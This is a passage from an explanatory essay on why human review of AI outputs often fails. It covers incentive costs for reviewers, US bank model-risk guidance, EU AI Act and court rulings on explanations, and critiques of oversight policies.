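Even skilled experts need an incentive to keep checking AI outputs for errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this incentive becomes more expensive to provide as AI improves. When errors are rare, careful reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that are right, so a company has to pay them more to stay vigilant. Bastani and Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine.

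An invented example shows how this can happen. A travel insurer's AI recommends decisions on claims, and a wrong decision costs the insurer £1,000. A reviewer can find 60% of the errors by checking, but each check takes effort that she values at £3. The insurer can't see whether she has really checked, so it pays her a bonus for every claim that is decided correctly. She will check only if

bonus × error rate × 0.6 ≥ £3.

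| AI's error rate | Average loss prevented by a check | Bonus needed | Average bonus paid per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £120 | £25 | £23 |
| 5% | £30 | £100 | £98 |
| 1% | £6 | £500 | £498 |

In all three rows, a check takes £3 worth of effort and prevents a larger loss, so it is worth making. But the insurer would pay for it only in the first row. In the other two, the bonus mostly rewards the reviewer for decisions the AI would have got right without her. The insurer could cut her salary to offset the bonus, but only up to a point, because few people would take a job that could leave them with almost nothing after an unlucky month.

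Bastani and Cachon reportedly conclude that a company might sensibly delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert. In this example, the insurer should still choose the better AI. With a 5% error rate and no checks, it loses £50 per claim. With a 20% error rate and checks, it loses £103, made up of £80 from the remaining errors and £23 in bonuses. The less reliable AI would make sense only under other assumptions, such as people being able to find nearly all of its errors.

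The insurer could instead pay the reviewer for each error she finds. At a 1% error rate she would need £500 per error, but she would find one in only 0.6% of claims, so the average cost would be £3 per claim. The insurer must be able to confirm that the errors are real, or it would be paying her to dispute correct recommendations. It could also plant known errors among the claims. If these raised the share of wrong recommendations she sees from 1% to 5%, the reward she needs per error would fall to £100.

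Knowledge at Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Cachon says in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high". His argument describes what a rational employee would do, and doesn't measure what real employees do. Many radiologists would check a scan carefully without a bonus because they care about the patient. But their time is limited, and a hospital that counts only the number of scans they read gives them an incentive not to check.

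### American guidance on challenging bank models

Since 2011, American bank regulators have asked banks to challenge their models. Their 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, became the standard reference for banks. On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. They also withdrew an older document on credit-scoring models, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

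The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by people with expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to get changes made. The Dutch intelligence officers had much expertise in police data and plenty of independence, but apparently no influence over the model.

Effective challenge concerns the whole model, whereas the loan officer disputes one output. The guidance loosely connects the two. It says that users can provide useful feedback, especially when results are unexpected, and that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. It also advises banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes. A bank following this advice would send its officers' reasons for overriding the model to the people who validate it.

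But no bank has to do so, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. A bank's lending model could therefore fall under the guidance while the language model that writes the reasons officers read does not. Those reasons may influence officers more than the score does. Banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for such tools, but an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that they have to work out many of these questions alone. The regulators plan to ask for information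 about these kinds of AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### European law

The European Union has chosen binding rules. Its AI Act treats the assessment of a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, along with hiring and many medical uses. Several articles bear on disputes:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs.
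- **Article 14** requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output.
- **Article 26** requires organisations to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

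Article 14 lets the carpenter's loan officer override the model, and together with Article 26 it should mean she has the training and authority to do so. But neither article expressly requires the bank to record her reason or to consider it when developers next update the model. The bank could meet these duties and still make the same mistake with the plumber.

A change to the law in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

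European data protection law gives some people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

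The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the model. A fluent paragraph about unstable employment would not satisfy the court if the model had never used employment. The ruling also gives the explanation to the person with the best reason to dispute the decision. The carpenter knows about his van without opening a tax return, so he can object at once if the bank tells him that his fall in income caused the refusal.

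This right applies to automated decisions, so a bank might argue that its loan officer makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had already held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose officers follow nearly every recommendation would therefore find it harder to argue that a person decided.

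### Whether oversight rules protect people

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies protect the public much less than they seem to. He also objects that this apparent protection makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, officials can blame the person who approved the output instead of those who chose the system.

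Much of the evidence on explanations supports Green's first objection, including the experiment in which heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The objection still applies when a rule adds explanations to human oversight, because explanations often increased people's agreement with wrong advice. It can also be made against the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment."

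The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample. They had independent evidence and the authority to act on it, and they investigated many of the families whose risk the faulty tool had underestimated. This suggests that oversight can work under some conditions, which a policy could require. The AI Act partly does so by requiring competence and authority, but an expert may still have no independent evidence, or too little time because her employer won't pay for more.

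A different reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe other roles, such as taking responsibility for a decision or treating the person affected by it with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify which role the person is meant to fill. The carpenter may reasonably want to plead his case to a person, even one who predicts defaults no better than the model does. But that reply doesn't help a bank that defends an unreliable model on the grounds that an officer checks every output.

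Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Passi and Singh (2026) also argue, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, that a human in the loop is not enough. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and discuss checking an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it as separate practices. They make recommendations to both the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them.

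Requiring evidence first would slow adoption, and an agency might keep using a worse method while it ran the tests. People make mistakes without AI too, so a fair test would compare officers using the model with the organisation's current process. If the carpenter's bank followed Green's approach, it would run that test on old loans before officers used the scores on new applications, and count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. If they caught too few, the bank would have to improve the model or do without it, because requiring another signature would not make the officers better at finding mistakes.
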